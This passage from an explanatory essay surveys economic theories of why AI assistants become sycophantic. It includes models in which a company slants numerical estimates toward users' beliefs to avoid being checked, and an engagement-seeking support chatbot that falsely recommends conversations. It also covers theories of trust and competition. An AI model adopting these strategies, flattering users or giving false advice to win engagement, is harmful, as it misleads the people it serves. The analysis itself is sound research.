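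The effect is easiest to see if the company advertises near perfection. A check that finds a sizeable error then does so much damage that the spread of the answers hardly matters by comparison. The company's best answer is the one with the lowest chance of a check multiplied by the average squared error that a check would find. For an honest answer in the example, that squared error is 50. Suppose the user checks 20% of the answers that match her belief exactly, and one percentage point more for every million of difference:

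| Answer | Chance of a check | Average squared error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 million | 26% | 51 | 13.3 |
| 45 million (honest) | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |
| 44 million | 24% | 51 | 12.2 |
| 43 million | 23% | 54 | 12.4 |

The company now does best with an answer of about 44 million, which is sycophantic. Moving the answer 1 million towards the user's belief hardly adds to the error, but it avoids one check in 25. Prendergast's firm pays its analyst for agreeing with his superior, whereas this company gains from agreement only because people look less closely at answers that agree with them.

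A company that promises less has a weaker reason to do this. Cheng and Reshidi prove that some answers must be sycophantic if a certain condition holds. When the advertised evidence is only three times as precise as the real evidence, the example does not meet that condition, however steeply the checks increase. The ratio would have to be at least about 3.5. Some answers might still be sycophantic at lower ratios, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

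Cheng and Reshidi illustrate a case in which the advertised evidence is about 75 times as precise as the real evidence, and the chance of a check rises from zero towards a quarter as answers become more surprising. The company then does best by shifting about 85% of answers towards the user's belief. It exaggerates the most surprising answers, because making them bolder hardly raises the chance of a check. An assistant that is superb at mathematics and mediocre at tax law might have a gap that large between advertised and real precision, but they do not estimate the gap for any real assistant.

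### Which topics should produce the most agreement

The theory predicts that sycophancy fades on topics where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised, because checking its answers reveals little. It also fades on topics where the assistant knows almost nothing. Honest answers there would all lie close to the user's belief and reveal how little the assistant knows, so the company spreads the answers out. If sycophancy occurs at all, it should therefore be most common on topics between these extremes.

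If the company advertises a higher standard while the assistant stays the same on the user's topic, each check does the company more damage, so it has more reason to avoid checks. An assistant that set a new record in mathematics could therefore become more sycophantic about tax, even if its knowledge of tax had not changed.

The existing evidence does not test these predictions very well. Cheng and Reshidi cite a finding by Celebi and colleagues that models adopted false claims more often in international law than in elementary mathematics, but that study used multiple-choice questions, and the theory is about numerical estimates. They also cite Ranaldi and Pucci's report that models give way to users more on matters of opinion than on questions with a right answer. A check cannot reveal the truth about a matter of opinion, so that result needs some other explanation. Researchers could instead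 ask an assistant for estimates on topics where they know how accurate it is, and see whether it leans most towards the user's view where its accuracy is moderate.

### Whether companies do this on purpose

The theory assumes that a company sets its policy in advance and that users know what the policy is. The first assumption is fairly realistic, since a company can't consider each question as it arrives but can shape the assistant's answers during training. Conlon and Schwardmann found that making three models reason much more or much less before replying changed the share of supportive arguments by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction. This is consistent with training fixing the slant, but it doesn't show whether the company intended the slant or produced it by accident.

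There is little evidence that AI companies deliberately make their models agreeable. OpenAI described the agreeable GPT-4o update as a mistake and withdrew it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many users believe sycophancy is a business decision to keep people engaged and attract subscribers. They may be right, but like other outsiders, they have not seen the company's decisions.

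A company might arrive at such a policy without planning it. If it tries several versions of an assistant and keeps the one that users stay with longest, it may select a version whose mistakes users rarely discover. However, trial and error would probably find only a rough version of the theory's best policy, because that policy depends on how good the assistant is at each topic and how often people check each kind of answer.

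The assumption that users know the policy is less realistic. Suppose the user in the example initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is as good as advertised, and believes that it answers honestly either way. An answer that matches her belief lowers that probability to 45%, while one that is 20 million away raises it to 76%. If she never checked, a company could always impress her more by exaggerating more. Companies therefore have more reason to exaggerate when users don't suspect any distortion, at least until those users start checking surprising answers.

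Checking surprising answers more often is also odd for a user who only wants to be accurate. Cheng and Reshidi show that if assistants answered honestly, a surprising answer would be more likely to come from the better assistant, so she would have less reason to check it. Checking it more makes sense if mistakes hurt her more when she departs from what she already believes. This is true of a manager whose superiors blame her for errors only when she changes the existing plan. The theory may therefore fit cautious managers better than people who are simply curious.

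If the theory is right, the company would still have an incentive to make its assistant agree with users even if developers stopped rewarding agreement in training. Publishing the assistant's accuracy on each topic could help more, because a user who already knew how accurate it was on tax questions would not need to judge this from its answers.

### Keeping people talking

A company may also care more about how long people talk to its assistant than about how reliable they think it is. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional support chatbot that seeks engagement. In an invented example, talking to the chatbot would help a user 30% of the time, but she will talk only if she thinks the chance of help is at least 60%, so without advice she stays away. If the chatbot can tell when a conversation would help, its best policy for engagement is to recommend one every time it would, and also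 29% of the time when it wouldn't. A recommendation then means a 60% chance of help, which is just enough for her to accept, and she ends up talking half of the time.

A user who insists on a 75% chance hears a false recommendation in only 14% of the unhelpful cases, so sceptical people get more truthful messages. On average, neither user is worse off than without the chatbot's advice, provided she knows the policy. A user who believed every recommendation would always hear one and would often waste her time.

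This chatbot has to overcome the user's doubts rather than echo them, so it is not a yes-man, but it shows that a company can gain from misleading people who understand what it is doing. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a study of language models that compete for audiences, points out that companies have clear incentives to optimise models for competitive markets. AI companies have some guardrails against catastrophic outcomes, but according to the study, no comparable constraints apply to models trained to make sales or attract engagement on social media.

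A company that seeks engagement has reason to make its assistant more agreeable only if users want that. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed no demand for more sycophancy than the ordinary chatbot provided. Conlon and Schwardmann note that companies may already have adjusted their models to the level users prefer. In that case, competition for users would keep sycophancy roughly where it is.

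### Why people overtrust sources that agree with them

People may choose an agreeable source without any taste for flattery, because they think it is more accurate. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, show how a small bias in someone's own reasoning can lead to a large mistake about whom to trust. The people in their theory never find out the truth. They judge each source by comparing its reports with their own reasoning over many questions, and they wrongly assume that their own reasoning is unbiased. In the simplest version, they end up with

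trust = source's accuracy + (own bias × source's bias) / own accuracy

Here, accuracy means correlation with the truth, and bias means correlation with some slant, such as a political ideology or optimism about one's own projects.

Suppose a manager's own reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and an optimistic bias of 0.1. One of her advisers has an accuracy of 0.6 and no bias, and another has an accuracy of 0.4 and an optimistic bias of 0.5. She correctly trusts the first at 0.6, but she trusts the second at 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.65, so she prefers the worse adviser.

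She makes this mistake because she knows her own reasoning is poor. Even a perfect adviser's reports would have a correlation of only 0.2 with it, so she treats small differences in agreement as important. The two advisers' reports have correlations of 0.12 and 0.13 with her reasoning, and that difference is enough to mislead her. If her own accuracy were 0.5, she would trust the optimist at 0.5 and choose the better adviser. People are therefore most easily misled on subjects they know little about, which is also where they most need advice.

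*Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar error in an experiment with human advisers. Participants thought people who shared their politics were better at unrelated tasks, and turned to them for help even when others were more accurate. Political loyalty may explain some of this, and people may not feel that loyalty towards software.

In the theory of Gentzkow and colleagues, each source has a fixed slant, so one that appeals to optimists puts off pessimists. An AI assistant can lean towards optimism with one user and pessimism with another, and so gain undeserved trust from both.

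### Whether competition helps

Competition between news outlets can increase slant. Gentzkow and colleagues consider an audience with equal numbers of people biased in each direction. Outlets earn more from readers who trust them more, but each increase in trust adds less revenue than the last. A monopolist does best by being perfectly accurate, because any slant that wins trust on one side loses it on the other. If entering the market is cheap, rivals appear that cater to each side.

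For a reader with the same accuracy (0.2) and bias (0.1) as the manager, the most trusted outlet has an accuracy of 0.89 and a bias of 0.45. In the simplest case she trusts this outlet completely, while her trust in a perfectly accurate one would be only 0.89. The slanted outlet could have been perfectly accurate at no extra cost, but she would then have trusted it less.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, reach a much more hopeful conclusion. In their theory, several companies each want to influence what a user does, and none shares her interests exactly. They prove that she can still do nearly as well as she would with an assistant built only to serve her interests, if some weighted average of the companies' interests is close to her own.

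Their main illustration is a doctor who uses AI assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is right for half of her patients and drug B for the other half. The right drug is worth 1 to a patient and the wrong one nothing. Each company cares about patients as much as the doctor does, but also gains 2 whenever she prescribes its own drug:

| Assistant the doctor uses | Doctor's average payoff | Company A's | Company B's |
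|---|---|---|---|
| One that always recommends A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| An honest one, from either company | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Company A would like the doctor to use an assistant that favours its drug. But company B can offer an honest one, and she will switch to it because it serves her patients better. B might first try an assistant that favours its own drug slightly less than A's assistant favours A's. A could win her back with a slightly more honest one, and this continues until she gets honest advice. The companies' commercial interests cancel out because they are competing for the same sales, so any sale one gains is lost to the other.

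More generally, if the closest weighted average differs from the user's interests by at most ε in every situation, she loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned assistant. This holds if she tries all the assistants and keeps the best one. It also holds if she consults all of them, as long as a perfectly aligned assistant could lead her to her best choice.

This protection can disappear when the companies' interests don't conflict. If the drug industry as a whole sponsored both assistants, it would gain from any prescription, whoever made the drug, and would gain little from either assistant telling the doctor that a patient needs no drug. Similarly, if all AI companies benefited from users feeling validated, averaging their interests would not remove that shared bias.

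Collina and colleagues tested whether a combination of models matches people's views better than the best single model. In one test, a language model rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, and its ratings stood in for the user's values. They then reworded the model's instructions in 100 ways to imitate failed attempts to match those values. The best weighted combination of these versions had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75%. A plain average did worse than the best single version on films, so the choice of weights matters. In a third test, combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's survey answers better than the best single model did.

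Some improvement over the best single model was likely, because using that model alone is one of the possible combinations. Collina and colleagues evaluated the weights on data they had not used to choose them, so the gain is more than a statistical artefact. But rewording instructions does not reproduce the commercial interests of different companies. The tests also measured average error, while the theorem requires the combination to be close to the user's interests in every situation that matters.

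They also simulated small markets with up to six assistants. The user always did at least as well as the theory guarantees, and adding a second assistant usually improved her outcome considerably. Like the doctor, these simulated users could work out exactly how useful each assistant was.

This assumption largely explains why the two theories disagree. In Collina and colleagues' model, the user picks the assistant that helps her most, so companies have to offer good advice to influence her, whereas in Gentzkow and colleagues' model, the reader picks the source that agrees best with her own flawed reasoning, so outlets have to slant their coverage. Collina and colleagues also assume that companies care about what users do, not about winning customers. Real AI companies compete for subscriptions and attention, which would give them another reason to be honest with users who can recognise good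 advice and to flatter those who can't.

An assistant's ability to adapt to each user could help or harm that user. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the authors' earlier theory to many users who want different things. If companies can offer each user a different version, every user does nearly as well as with an aligned assistant, under a condition similar to the earlier one. If each company has to offer everyone the same version, there can be an equilibrium in which no user learns anything useful. A company may withhold information from everyone to stop some users from acting on it in ways the company dislikes.

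But an assistant that adapts to each user can also learn her opinions and lean towards them. She can guard against this by testing assistants on questions whose answers she knows or can check. That is harder on a subject she knows little about, and good results on other subjects are a poor guide to an assistant's reliability on that one.
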